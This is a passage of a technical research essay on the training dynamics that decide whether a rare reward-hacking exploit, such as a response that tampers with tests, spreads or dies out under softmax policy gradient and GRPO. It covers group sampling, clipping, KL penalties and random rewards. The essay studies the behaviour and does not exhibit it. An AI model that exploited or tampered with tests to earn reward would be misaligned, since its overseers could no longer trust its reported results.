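For a gap of 0.1, λ is 0.1003, so the exponent is almost exactly γ, and the power law does not come from treating the steps as infinitely small. Baudry and colleagues' proof also relies on a losing streak. A streak of a length proportional to the logarithm of T brings the probability of the better option below 1/(2T), after which the policy will more likely than not fail to sample it again within T updates. They conclude that for α above λ, the regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1−λ/α). A delay with a power-law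 tail of index γ implies the same growth, because the expected regret adds up the share of runs that are still stuck at each moment. They also conjecture that in hard cases the expected squared probability of the worse option shrinks as t^(−Δ/α), which matches the tail in the model.

Baudry and colleagues ran simulations that allow a direct check, with 10,000 independent learners at each of four learning rates. Each learner chose between two options with rewards of +1 or −1, averaging 0.1 for one option and 0 for the other. They counted a run as failed if it did worse than choosing at random. If the delay has index γ, quadrupling the training time should divide the share of failed runs by 4^γ.

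| Learning rate α | γ | Failed after 5,000 updates | Failed after 20,000 updates | Share remaining | Predicted share, 4^(−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.06% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 7.6% | 3.6% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 19.9% | 15.5% | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The agreement is close, even in the first row, where 0.06 percent is only six runs. The share of slow runs rises smoothly with the learning rate and does not jump at γ = 1, the threshold in the theorems where the average becomes infinite.

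### With more options, noise can pick the winner

A language model can respond to a prompt in far more than two ways, and on a hard problem most responses fail. These failures make the dynamics different from the two-response case, because they let the effects of chance reinforce themselves.

Suppose one option has the highest reward, a second has a slightly lower reward, and many others have very low rewards. All start out equally likely. As training removes the bad options, their probability passes to the two good ones. Both good options have above-average rewards at this stage, so whichever has pulled ahead by chance is sampled more often, receives more reinforcement and pulls further ahead. With only two options this doesn't happen, because only the better one is ever above average.

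Lattimore gives an informal calculation of which of the two good options wins. Let Δ be the gap between them, α the learning rate, and 1 the noise variance. The better option's lead is then roughly normally distributed, with mean 2Δ and standard deviation √α, both multiplied by the same growing factor. The better option wins reliably only if √α is well below Δ, which means a learning rate of the order of Δ². With a gap of 0.002 and a learning rate of 0.0004, the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 0.2, and the second-best option wins about 42 percent of the time. That learning rate is a fifth of the gap, so with only two options γ would be 5 and long delays would be very rare.

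The theorem requires the number of options to be at least proportional to the logarithm of n/Δ, where n is the number of updates, and the learning rate to lie between a constant times Δ² and a constant divided by the number of options. It also assumes that only the two good options have noisy rewards, which simplifies the proof. Under these conditions, there is a fixed chance, regardless of n, that the better option's probability stays moderate or negligible throughout all n updates. Lattimore's simulations with ordinary discrete updates show the same behaviour with many options but not with three, which suggests that the large number of bad options is essential.

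Jia and Ouyang proved a result that seems to contradict this. For d options with reward variances of at most 1, they obtain logarithmic regret for any learning rate below 2Δ/d, a limit that is linear in the gap Δ rather than quadratic. But their bound includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of options. With ten options, a smallest gap of 0.01 and a largest gap of 1, the constant exceeds 10¹⁶, so the bound holds even if the policy favours the wrong option for longer than any training run lasts.

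For the discrete algorithm, Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proved that a learning rate of

α ≤ Δmin² / (120 · Δmax · ln(nk))

is small enough for k options and n updates, where Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest gaps. The proof shows that at such a rate the best option almost never falls far behind any of the others. If all inferior options are equally bad, the two gaps are the same and the condition becomes linear in the gap. Lattimore calls the requirement disappointing but doubts that anyone can remove the square in general, because that would require the discrete algorithm to behave better than its continuous version. The number of options matters in its own right too. Baudry and colleagues proved that, over a long enough run, the learning rate must fall in inverse proportion to it, and they conjecture a critical rate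 of about 2Δ divided by the number of options.

Another simulation had ten options, with average rewards of 0.1 for the best, 0 for the second and −1 for the other eight. At a learning rate of 0.5, about 30 percent of runs failed. The distribution of total regret had two peaks, one for runs that had found the best option and one for runs that had not, with few runs in between.

On a problem where most responses fail, an exploit that earns slightly more reward than an honest solution corresponds to the best option here. It can lose to the honest solution early in training, while the failures are disappearing, even though γ for those two alone is well above 1. The theorem assumes that all options start out equally likely. A rare exploit starts out much less likely than the honest solution, so it is even more likely to lose.

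### Suppressed, not extinct

In population genetics, a lost allele cannot return without mutation, but an exploit that has lost under the ordinary softmax gradient still can, again because of the factor x(1 − x).

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) showed that the noise in the updates shrinks along with the average progress, so a small constant learning rate is enough for the policy to converge to the best option. It also showed that no option's probability can shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, which is slow enough for every option to keep reappearing. At one rollout per update, a behaviour with a probability of exactly 1/t would appear about seven times between update 1,000 and update 1,000,000, and about seven more times by update 1,000,000,000.

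Mei, Dai and colleagues then removed the restriction on the learning rate in *Small steps no more* (2024). They proved that if rewards are bounded and no two options have the same average reward, the policy converges to the best option with probability one at any constant learning rate. This proof, mentioned earlier, assumes unlimited training.

Suppose that a policy with two options sampled the exploit only finitely many times and wrote honest code forever after. If an event happens only finitely often, its probabilities over all updates have a finite sum (with probability one), so the sum of x would be finite. Each honest rollout lowers θ by at most an amount proportional to x, so the total movement of θ would also be finite, and x could not approach zero. But then the sum of x would be infinite, which is a contradiction. The argument fails under the natural gradient, because an honest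 rollout moves θ by about the same amount however rare the exploit is. The paper cites earlier work showing that a policy trained with the natural gradient and a constant learning rate can commit to one option forever, even an inferior one, so true extinction is possible there, as in Kimura's equation.

A run that would converge given unlimited time can still take a very long time to do so, as the experiments in *Small steps no more* show. They used four options with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Earlier theory would have required a learning rate below about 0.00007 for this problem. The researchers tried rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, each with ten seeds and a million updates per run. All runs at 1 and 10 converged quickly. One of the ten runs at 100 and three of the ten at 1,000 were still far from the best option at the end. Most of the other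 runs at 100 and 1,000 got closer to the optimum than any run at 1 or 10. One run at 100 made almost no progress for a long time and then recovered.

The paper does not explain why larger learning rates lead to longer plateaus. The index γ assumes small steps, so it can't explain this either, but a calculation for a single rollout suggests a reason. At a learning rate of 100, suppose that the policy's first rollout samples the second-best option and receives a reward of 0.15, one standard deviation above that option's average. The odds of the second-best option against the best then rise by a factor of e¹⁵, or about three million. Further rollouts of the second-best option barely change the policy, which already chooses it almost every time, and the best option is sampled only about once in three million updates. When the best option is sampled and receives its average reward of 0.2, its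 odds rise by a factor of e⁴⁰ in a single update. This would produce a long plateau followed by a sudden recovery.

For an exploit, "lost" means suppressed for longer than the training lasts. In the two-option model with a single parameter, if α = Δ = 1 and chance has reduced the exploit to one in 100,000 samples, it takes about 100,000 updates to become common again. In the experiments described in the background section, reward hacking emerged within a few hundred updates. A developer who stopped after 1,000 updates would see no sign of the exploit, but it could still become common if training continued with the same reward.

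The theorems behind this assume that each option has its own parameter. In *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025) studied policies whose options share parameters, as a neural network's responses do, so an update on one option also changes the others. They proved convergence to the best option at any constant learning rate, but only under conditions on how the options share parameters. One key condition is that some setting of the parameters ranks all the options in order of reward. No such setting exists in one of their examples, which has two parameters and four options that pay 9, 8, 7 and 6. From some starting points, the policy never converges to the option that pays 9, at any learning rate and even without noise. It can settle on the option that pays 8, because every path from there to the best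 option first leads through lower rewards. Being able to rank the options correctly is also not sufficient. In another example, with three options, the parameters can reproduce the rewards exactly, but the policy still fails to converge to the best option from some starting points.

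## How a rare exploit gains or loses probability in a single group of rollouts

In GRPO, the responses sampled in a group determine whether an exploit gains or loses probability. A simple model has one prompt and three kinds of response: the exploit, with probability x; honest solutions that pass the tests, with probability h; and failures, with probability f. Deng and colleagues use the same three categories (hacking, correct and other) in a simulator of reward hacking. Passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. Each kind of response has its own logit.

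Standard GRPO divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because the baseline is the group's mean reward, the advantages in a group add up to zero, and this simplifies the update. Each rollout pushes on the logit of its own kind and also shifts every logit in proportion to that kind's probability, but the second set of shifts cancels over the group. What remains is

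change in a kind's logit = (α/G) × (sum of the advantages of its rollouts).

A kind of response that does not appear in the group keeps its logit. Its probability can still change, because the softmax divides by a total that includes the other kinds.

### Groups in which every reward is the same

If all G rollouts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the group changes nothing. When each rollout earns the reward with probability q, this happens with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. They estimate how common these groups are from Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each. With groups of 8, 44 percent would be silent, compared with 17 percent for groups of 64. About 11 percent of the problems were solved every time or never, so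 larger groups would not help with those.

On a problem that the model never solves honestly, a group changes the policy only if it contains an exploit. With x = 0.1 percent and G = 16, 98.4 percent of groups contain none. If the exploit always works, nearly all the other groups make it more likely. Once the model solves a problem every time, its groups no longer change the policy, and a rare exploit keeps whatever probability it has left. Sampling the exploit doesn't change this if it earns the same reward as the honest solutions.

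Some trainers add a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the original model even in silent groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 problems that a model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates. Under such a penalty, an exploit that has become rarer than in the original model would tend to recover.

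### Groups with mixed rewards

Suppose that k of the G rollouts earn the reward. If none of them is an exploit, the logit of honest solutions rises by ασ and that of failures falls by ασ, where

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick prove a general version of this for any model: the update equals σ times the difference between the average gradient of the rewarded responses and that of the unrewarded ones. The step is largest when the group is evenly split.

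The exploit's logit doesn't change, but its probability changes by a fraction of about ασ(f − h), where f is the share of failures and h is the share of honest solutions. If honest solutions are more common than failures, the exploit's probability falls, because honest solutions gain more probability than failures lose. If failures are more common, it rises. In either case, the exploit always becomes less likely relative to honest solutions.

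The table gives exact results for α = 0.1, G = 16 and x = 0.1 percent. Honest solutions have a probability of about 80 percent on the easy prompt and 10 percent on the hard one. All changes are percentages of the previous value, so +4.7% raises the exploit's probability from 0.1 to about 0.105 percent.

| Prompt | Contents of the group | Change in exploit's probability | Change relative to honest solutions |
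|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 16 equal rewards | none | none |
| Easy | 13 honest solutions, 3 failures | −2.4% | −3.8% |
| Hard | 2 honest solutions, 14 failures | +2.7% | −3.3% |
| Hard | 1 successful exploit, 15 failures | +4.7% | +2.5% |
| Easy | 1 failed exploit, 13 honest solutions, 2 other failures | −3.9% | −5.1% |
| Hard | 1 failed exploit, 2 honest solutions, 13 other failures | +2.2% | −3.5% |
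| Easy | 1 successful exploit, 12 honest solutions, 3 failures | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Hard | 1 successful exploit, 2 honest solutions, 13 failures | +4.6% | −1.3% |

A successful exploit can lose probability on the easy prompt because it shares the credit with twelve honest solutions, and their combined growth outweighs its own. On the hard prompt, a failed exploit can gain probability because the other failures lose even more.

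That last result depends on treating all failures as a single option. Real failures differ, and penalising thirteen of them need not make thousands of others less likely, so less probability becomes available to the exploit. The softmax also distributes the freed probability in proportion to existing probabilities, so most of it goes to responses that are already common, whether right or wrong, as *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) points out.

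An exploit thus loses probability to honest solutions when it fails while they succeed, or when they receive more of the group's credit. The comparison with a Wright–Fisher population is misleading here because each Wright–Fisher generation replaces the whole population. In a population of 16, a type with a 0.1 percent chance per offspring would disappear in 98.4 percent of draws. When a policy draws 16 rollouts without finding the exploit, the exploit's probability stays the same if they all fail, and otherwise falls by at most a few percent of its value in the examples here.

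### The advantage of a lone success

A single success among G − 1 failures has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is 1 − 1/G, or 0.94 and 0.98 for the same group sizes. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that dropping the division shrinks the advantage almost threefold at G = 8 and by up to about ten times for groups of 64 to 128. The normalized advantage is slightly smaller in *ThinkPrior* (2026), at 3.75 rather than 3.87 for a group of 16, because it uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G.

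Any rare success receives the large advantage, however the model reached it. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) criticises the method for giving a very large weight to correct answers reached by luck. An exploit that works once receives the same weight. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the reward gap. If one exploit earns 1.01 and fifteen honest solutions earn 1, the exploit's advantage is still about 3.9, the same as if the honest solutions had earned 0.

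But a larger group does not make a lone success more powerful, because the update also divides by G. The exploit's logit rises by α√(G − 1)/G, which *falls* from 0.24α at G = 16 to 0.12α at G = 64. Larger groups speed up the exploit's growth because they find it more often. If only the exploit earns a reward, Bay and Yearick's formula for the expected step in its log-odds is

(α/G) · Σₖ C(G, k) xᵏ (1 − x)^(G−k) √(k(G − k)),

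where k runs from 1 to G − 1 and C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts out of G. While Gx is well below one, groups with a single exploit dominate the sum, and the result is close to αx√(G − 1). A group four times as large finds the exploit about four times as often, each discovery moves the logit half as far, and the expected growth doubles. Without scaling, the expected step is α(1 − 1/G)x(1 − x), which hardly depends on G.

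For x = 0.1 percent, this gives:

| Group size G | Chance that the group contains an exploit | Advantage of a lone success | Expected step with scaling | Expected step without scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.7 | 0.0017α | 0.0007α |
| 16 | 1.6% | 3.9 | 0.0039α | 0.0009α |
| 64 | 6.2% | 7.9 | 0.0078α | 0.0010α |
| 256 | 22.6% | 16.0 | 0.0149α | 0.0010α |

The growth with √G stops when most groups contain several exploits. The expected step then approaches α√(x(1 − x)), or 0.032α here.

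In the previous section's two-option example, the exploit took about 10,000 updates to become common. Scaling reduces this to about 2,600 with groups of 16 and about 600 with very large groups. The calculation keeps the number of prompts fixed, so a larger group also means more rollouts in total. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, hacking also began earlier with more rollouts per prompt.

### How clipping limits the gain

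Most implementations of GRPO limit how far one batch can move the policy, using a rule from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each token (a word or part of a word) in a rollout, the trainer computes the ratio ρ between its probability under the current policy and under the policy that produced the rollout. The trainer then maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₋, 1 + ε₊)A),

where A is the advantage and the clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. If A is positive, the gradient vanishes once ρ exceeds 1 + ε₊. If A is negative, it vanishes once ρ falls below 1 − ε₋.

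Because the limit applies to a ratio, it restricts rare tokens far more than common ones. In an example from *UP* (2026) with ε₊ = 0.28, a token with a probability of 1 percent stops gaining at 1.28 percent, whereas a token at 90 percent can rise to 100 percent. *BandPO* (2026) notes that the permitted rise is proportional to the old probability. *DAPO* (2025) found that the tokens held back by the upper limit had an average probability below 20 percent, and therefore raised only the upper limit, a change it calls Clip-Higher.

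If an exploit depends on one unlikely token with a probability of 0.1 percent, an upper clipping limit of 1.28 means the token needs at least 26 updates to reach 50 percent. With a limit of 1.2, it needs at least 35. Clipping thus prevents the jump that a single lucky rollout could cause under the natural gradient. The upper limit also affects recovery from bad luck. If a token's probability falls by the full 20 percent in one update and rises by the full 20 percent in the next, it ends up 4 percent below its starting point. If it can rise by 28 percent instead, it ends up 2.4 percent above.

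These limits only loosely constrain how much an exploit's probability can change. The ratio is exactly one at the first gradient step on a batch, so clipping can only act when the trainer takes several steps on the same rollouts, and a single large step can overshoot the limit. The rule also applies to each token separately, so if ten tokens in an exploit each become 28 percent more likely, the whole exploit becomes almost twelve times as likely. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tokens that clipping blocked most often for exceeding a ratio of 1.28 in one GRPO run. They include "Wait", "Instead", "Next" and "Since", which can open a new line of reasoning, and many ordinary words such as "the".

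Clipping does not directly protect a response that is missing from the batch, because its tokens do not appear in the formula. Nguyen and colleagues compared ratios on the training batch with those on a separate set of responses from the original model. Violations of the clipping limits stayed stable on the batch but grew steadily on the separate set.

### Responses missing from the group

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, studied how the missing responses affect the total probability of correct answers. They derived a "mass balance" for one update. Let Q be the total probability of correct answers, r₊ the reward for a correct answer and r₋ the reward for a wrong one, with r₊ ≥ 0 ≥ r₋. Let C₊ and C₋ be the sums of the squared probabilities of the correct and wrong answers in the group, each counted once, and U₊ and U₋ the same sums for answers missing from the group. S is the total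 probability of the sampled answers, with each weighted by its reward. Then

ΔQ = (α/G) · [(r₊ − S)(1 − Q)C₊ + (S − r₋)Q C₋ + S(Q U₋ − (1 − Q)U₊)].

The first two terms describe the sampled answers and are never negative, because rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones both shift probability towards the correct set. Liu and colleagues call the third term the "unsampled coupling". In a group where rewards outweigh penalties, S is positive and the update pushes down every unsampled answer. This reduces Q if the unsampled correct answers are sufficiently concentrated.

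The derivation depends on correctness only through the reward, so "correct" can be replaced by "rewarded" throughout, and an exploit that passes the tests belongs to the same set as an honest solution. Rad and colleagues tested this principle by corrupting the rewards in a Python coding task. Accuracy rose when correct programs were more likely to earn the reward than wrong ones, and fell when the reverse was true. But the reward errors were random, so the experiment gave the model no specific exploit to learn.

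Suppose an honest solution has a probability of 40 percent, an exploit has 10 percent, and countless different failures share the rest. The honest solution and the exploit each receive a reward of 1, and failures receive 0. If the group contains the exploit but not the honest solution, the bracket equals 0.0045 − 0.008, which is negative, so the update rewards the exploit but reduces the total probability of rewarded responses. The chance of missing the honest solution is 13 percent with four rollouts and 0.03 percent with sixteen.

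This fall happens because Liu and colleagues' simplified objective directly lowers the logits of missing answers. In the GRPO update at the start of this section, the logits of missing responses stay the same, those of sampled rewarded responses never fall, and those of sampled unrewarded responses never rise. If each response always earns the same reward, the total probability of rewarded responses therefore cannot fall. Rewarded responses still compete with each other for probability, though. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) extended the mass balance to show that missing rewarded responses can lose probability while the rewarded total grows. This can happen to an exploit when it is missing from the group and honest solutions earn the reward.

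A missing answer with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^G to the expected sums U₊ and U₋, so the coupling weakens as the group size G grows, but only slowly for a very rare answer. At p = 0.1 percent, the contribution is still 60 percent of p² in a group of 512.

Small groups have a different kind of protection, because they are often silent. Plyusov and colleagues calculated the probability that a group changes the policy without containing a particular rare rewarded behaviour:

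(1 − x)^G − (q − x)^G − (1 − q)^G,

where q is again the probability that a rollout earns the reward. For x = 0.1 percent and q = 50 percent, this is 50 percent with two rollouts, 99 percent with ten, 94 percent with 64, 60 percent with 512 and 2 percent with 4,096. Medium-sized groups are thus the most likely to reinforce an exploit's rivals in its absence.

Simulations support both effects. Liu and colleagues simulated a choice among 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, using groups of 4 to 51,200 samples per update. The correct tokens' total probability grew faster with larger groups, and with the largest, no correct token lost probability. Plyusov and colleagues repeated the simulation with a higher learning rate and more group sizes, and measured how much of the correct tokens' original probability survived. Small and very large groups preserved more of it than medium ones, but only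 groups of 131,072 preserved nearly all of it throughout. A typical correct token started with a probability of 0.0063 percent, so it appeared about eight times on average in a group of that size.

Liu and colleagues also continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. With 16 rollouts per prompt, its average mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 in 134 hours. With 512 rollouts, it reached 62.9 in 123 hours, and the coding score rose to 53.5, compared with 52.7 with 16 rollouts. The share of samples from groups with mixed rewards increased from 41 to 62 percent. But the 512-rollout run also used fewer prompts per step, a batch eight times as large and a higher learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of group size. Liu and colleagues also divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not of each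 group, so a lone success did not receive the √(G − 1) advantage.

Plyusov and colleagues' language-model experiment is more relevant to rare behaviour. They collected 1,263 correct solutions that the model Qwen2.5-7B was unlikely to produce, and measured how much less likely these became during training. The average negative log-likelihood rose by 0.19 with groups of 2, by 0.68 with groups of 8 and by 0.52 with groups of 32. The chance of finding at least one correct answer in 256 attempts was also worst with groups of 8, at 64 percent, compared with 75 percent for groups of 2 and 70 percent for groups of 32. Accuracy on a single attempt rose steadily with group size, from 36 to 39 percent, so a developer looking only at that number would have missed the loss.

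In a real network, a behaviour can also lose probability because of what training reinforces on other prompts. Nguyen and colleagues observed a model that could solve mathematics problems by writing code or by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words was initially more accurate on the training problems, and code gradually disappeared from the model's answers, even on a separate test, Minerva, where code had initially been more accurate.

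## What chance does when an exploit and an honest solution earn the same reward

When tests report only pass or fail, a correct program and a response that successfully tampers with the tests earn the same reward. Neither has an advantage over the other, and both gain probability from responses that fail.

Let q again be the pass rate, the probability that a response earns the reward by any means. An exploit that always passes has an advantage of 1 − q. This is 0.9 on a prompt the model passes 10 percent of the time and 0.1 on one it passes 90 percent of the time. GRPO divides these advantages by the standard deviation, giving 3 and 0.33, so the exploit is still reinforced much less on the easier prompt.

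Selection for the exploit therefore weakens as the model gets better at honest solutions. Under the natural gradient, selection can raise the exploit's probability only up to a limit, and any further increase has to come from chance. Selection increases the probabilities of all passing responses by the same percentage, so the exploit's share of them is unchanged when the failures are gone. An exploit that starts at a probability of 0.1 percent can reach 1 percent through selection if the initial pass rate is 10 percent, but only 0.11 percent if the initial pass rate is 90 percent.

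Noise can shrink as selection weakens, so chance does not always matter more. For a rare exploit that always works, the noise term v is about (1 − q)², which shrinks faster than the reward gap Δ. An exploit that fails 5 percent of the time adds noise that does not shrink. Its ratio Δ/v is 1.1 at a pass rate q of 10 percent, 2.3 at 70 percent, 1.0 at 90 percent and 0.2 at 94 percent, so chance dominates only when the rest of the policy is almost as reliable as the exploit.

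### The more common solution pulls ahead

The ordinary softmax gradient is not neutral even between responses with equal rewards. It raises the logit of a passing response in proportion to how often the policy samples that response, so the more common one gains more. If h is the probability of the honest solution, the logarithm of x/h changes on average by

α(1 − q)(x − h)

per update, with α as the rate per logit. A rare exploit therefore loses ground to a common honest solution without any bad luck.

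Suppose the exploit starts at 0.1 percent and the honest solution at 10 percent. The table shows the exploit's share, without noise, when training has reduced failures to 1 percent.

| Gradient | Failures | Exploit's probability | Share of passing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | any | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Ordinary | one option | 0.03% | 1 in 3,000 |
| Ordinary | very many rare options | 0.001% | 1 in 90,000 |

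The exploit does worst in the last case because the logit of each rare failure hardly moves. The honest solution's logit has to rise much further to displace all the failures, and it ends up above the exploit's.

Rad and colleagues derived the same effect for GRPO with any number of correct solutions. In their noise-free equation, a solution's share of the correct responses grows if it exceeds the sum of the squares of all the shares, which is the probability that two randomly chosen correct responses use the same solution. The solution that is most common at the start eventually displaces the others.

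The outcome depends heavily on what counts as one solution. If the honest 10 percent consisted of a thousand unrelated programs at 0.01 percent each, the exploit would be the most common single option and would pull ahead of all of them. In a real network, different correct programs share parameters, so reinforcing one also helps others, and they behave like something between a single solution and a thousand unrelated ones. The exploit also starts ahead on hard prompts where tampering is more common than honest success, which is one reason the order of easy and hard prompts could affect when exploitation begins.

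Chance can overturn a head start only if it is small. While the two solutions are almost equally common, the lead grows exponentially, and so does any early random disturbance. To a first approximation, the accumulated noise has the same effect as a random change in the initial log-odds with a standard deviation of at most

√(α(1 − q)/B),

where q is the initial pass rate. The ratio of learning rate to batch size thus appears here as well. With α = 0.1, B = 8 and q = 10 percent, the standard deviation is 0.11. An honest solution that starts out 10 percent more common than the exploit then loses in about 18 percent of runs, but one that starts out twice as common almost never loses. In a Wright–Fisher population with two equally fit types, the rarer one would still win a third of the time from two to one.

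### A theorem about equally good options

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues studied a policy with K good options that earn a reward of 1 and one bad option that earns 0. The theorem mentioned earlier shows that, in this setting, REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty settle on one good option.

The proof first shows that the bad option disappears, because its logit can only fall. The proof then tracks whichever good option is currently the most common. On average, this leader gains at least as much as any other good option, a property the paper calls "self-enforcing". Random steps keep the policy from staying at a tie. The odds against the leader therefore shrink on average at every step and must end at zero.

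The theorem requires a small learning rate α. Because the exponential curves upward, random movement in the logits raises the expected odds of the trailing options. This increase is proportional to α², while the leader's average gain is proportional to α, so the gain is larger when α is small enough. The paper does not give a threshold.

For plain REINFORCE, which has no baseline, the argument does not quite guarantee a permanent winner. The leader's average gain is also proportional to the probability of failure, so it vanishes as failures do. The noise remains, because every rewarded rollout still moves the logits. Suppose there are two good options and no failures, and the first option has probability p. Each update raises that option's log-odds by 2α(1 − p) with probability p and lowers them by 2αp with probability 1 − p, so the average change is exactly zero. A process of this kind never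 settles permanently, so the lead keeps switching between the two options, though at longer and longer intervals. The policy still spends nearly all its time close to one option or the other.

GRPO behaves differently because a group in which every response passes produces no update. The leader's gain and the noise both come only from groups with mixed rewards, and within those groups the gain does not vanish. The collapse is therefore permanent, but it becomes extremely slow as failures become rare. When 1 percent of responses fail, 8 percent of groups of eight have mixed rewards, and when 0.01 percent fail, only 0.08 percent do. A real run can easily end while the policy still uses both the exploit and the honest solution.

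Dang and colleagues also measured a loss of variety in practice. As they trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B further with PPO on grade-school mathematics, its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but it could become less likely to find a correct answer in many attempts. This fits a policy that concentrates on fewer solutions, although it does not show whether the policy settled on them by chance or because they started out more likely.

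### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty changes the outcome. Dang and colleagues proved that if REINFORCE with such a penalty converges, the good options keep the proportions that they had in the original model. The penalized objective is at its maximum when each option's probability is proportional to

p₀ · e^(r/β),

where p₀ is its original probability, r its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Options with the same reward get the same factor, so their ratio does not change. The value of β determines only how many failures remain.

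An exploit that starts at 0.1 percent beside an honest solution at 10 percent therefore rises to about 1 percent if the KL penalty is weak enough for failures to almost disappear. The ordinary gradient alone would make the exploit rarer, as the table above shows. The penalty thus preserves a rare exploit along with every other unusual response that passes. If the exploit starts out more common than the honest solution, the penalty keeps it from taking over completely.

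*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same proportional growth for a trainer that has the reward for every response. It also considers a trainer that has rewards only for a finite sample of responses and treats all others as failures. A correct response is then more likely to gain probability if it was common to begin with, because the sample is more likely to include it. A sample of 256 responses would usually miss the 0.1 percent exploit but almost certainly include the honest solution. Exploits that the sample missed would lose probability despite the penalty.

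### Training on coin flips

Rewards that have nothing to do with the response offer a more direct way to isolate chance, because they remove selection.

The noise term that Rad and colleagues use for GRPO, mentioned earlier, also applies here. If pᵢ and pⱼ are the probabilities of two kinds of response, the random changes in one update have

variance α²ν · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/G and covariance −α²ν · pᵢpⱼ/G.

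This is the Wright–Fisher pattern for several types, in which any share one type gains by chance is lost by the others. They credit the equation to an earlier workshop paper, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*. The factor ν depends on how the algorithm scales rewards. They do not calculate ν, so the equation predicts the form of the noise but not its size.

In their Python experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems with groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty. In one condition, every program, correct or not, had a 50 percent chance of earning the reward. After 1,410 updates, accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five seeds, was 13.4 percent, 0.6 points higher than before training. With accurate rewards, it rose by 8 points.

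Rad and colleagues describe the small change as consistent with neutral evolution. The change does show that coin flips gave the model little systematic help, but not how much genetic drift took place, because the average change from drift is zero however strong the drift is. If a behaviour starts at 10 percent in each of ten runs and ends at zero in nine of them and 100 percent in the other, the average is still 10 percent.

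The variance between runs does measure it. In a neutral Wright–Fisher population of size N that starts with frequency x₀, the variance between replicate populations after t generations is

x₀(1 − x₀) · [1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵗ].

If a behaviour started at 10 percent in every run and the standard deviation across runs was 5 percentage points after 1,410 updates, N would be about 50,000. Five runs would give only a rough estimate because, for normally distributed results, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

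Accuracy over hundreds of problems is also a poor measure of drift. Independent random changes on 594 problems largely cancel, so a standard deviation of 10 points on each problem would give average accuracy a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. The 1,410 updates covered the training problems only twice, so each problem's rollouts contributed to only two updates. A better test would follow the frequency of one behaviour, such as tampering, across many runs.

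### Random rewards are not purely neutral

Earlier researchers had found that random rewards sometimes improve a model. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They published results for hundreds of individual runs with random rewards, so we can look at the variance between runs. They mainly trained checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of the open language model OLMo-2-7B and tested them on arithmetic word problems.

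They varied the text of the training prompts for one late checkpoint, which started at about 20.5 percent accuracy. Each condition in the table had 32 runs of 500 updates. The standard deviations are calculated from the published results of the individual runs.

| Training prompts | Average final accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that changed by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
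| Arithmetic problems | 14.0% | 19.1 points | 21 |
| Random tokens with a mathematics instruction | 17.5% | 16.2 points | 16 |
| Random tokens alone | 20.4% | 1.7 points | 0 |

The averages for the two kinds of random tokens differ by less than 3 points, but the variances differ by a factor of about 90. With the instruction, one run reached 68.5 percent and several fell to zero. The trained weights moved about equally far in both conditions, so how far the parameters move at random does not determine how much a particular behaviour changes.

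Mao and colleagues also proved that the average gradient is exactly zero when the rewards are fair coin flips. Exchanging heads and tails reverses every advantage in a group, and both outcomes are equally likely. The variance of the gradient is proportional to

(1 − 2^(1−G))/G,

which is 1.76 times as large for groups of 4 as for groups of 8. In a comparison with five runs per group size at each of three checkpoints, the variance of the accuracy changes was about 6 to 14 times as large with groups of 4. The direction agrees with the theory, but variances from five runs are very imprecise. An earlier sweep of 1,224 runs found large gains about equally often with both group sizes, in 11.4 and 10.9 percent of runs.

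Probabilities can change on average even when the average gradient is zero, because of the same curvature that produces the mutation-like term. The optimizer also transforms the gradient before applying it, which can make the average step non-zero.

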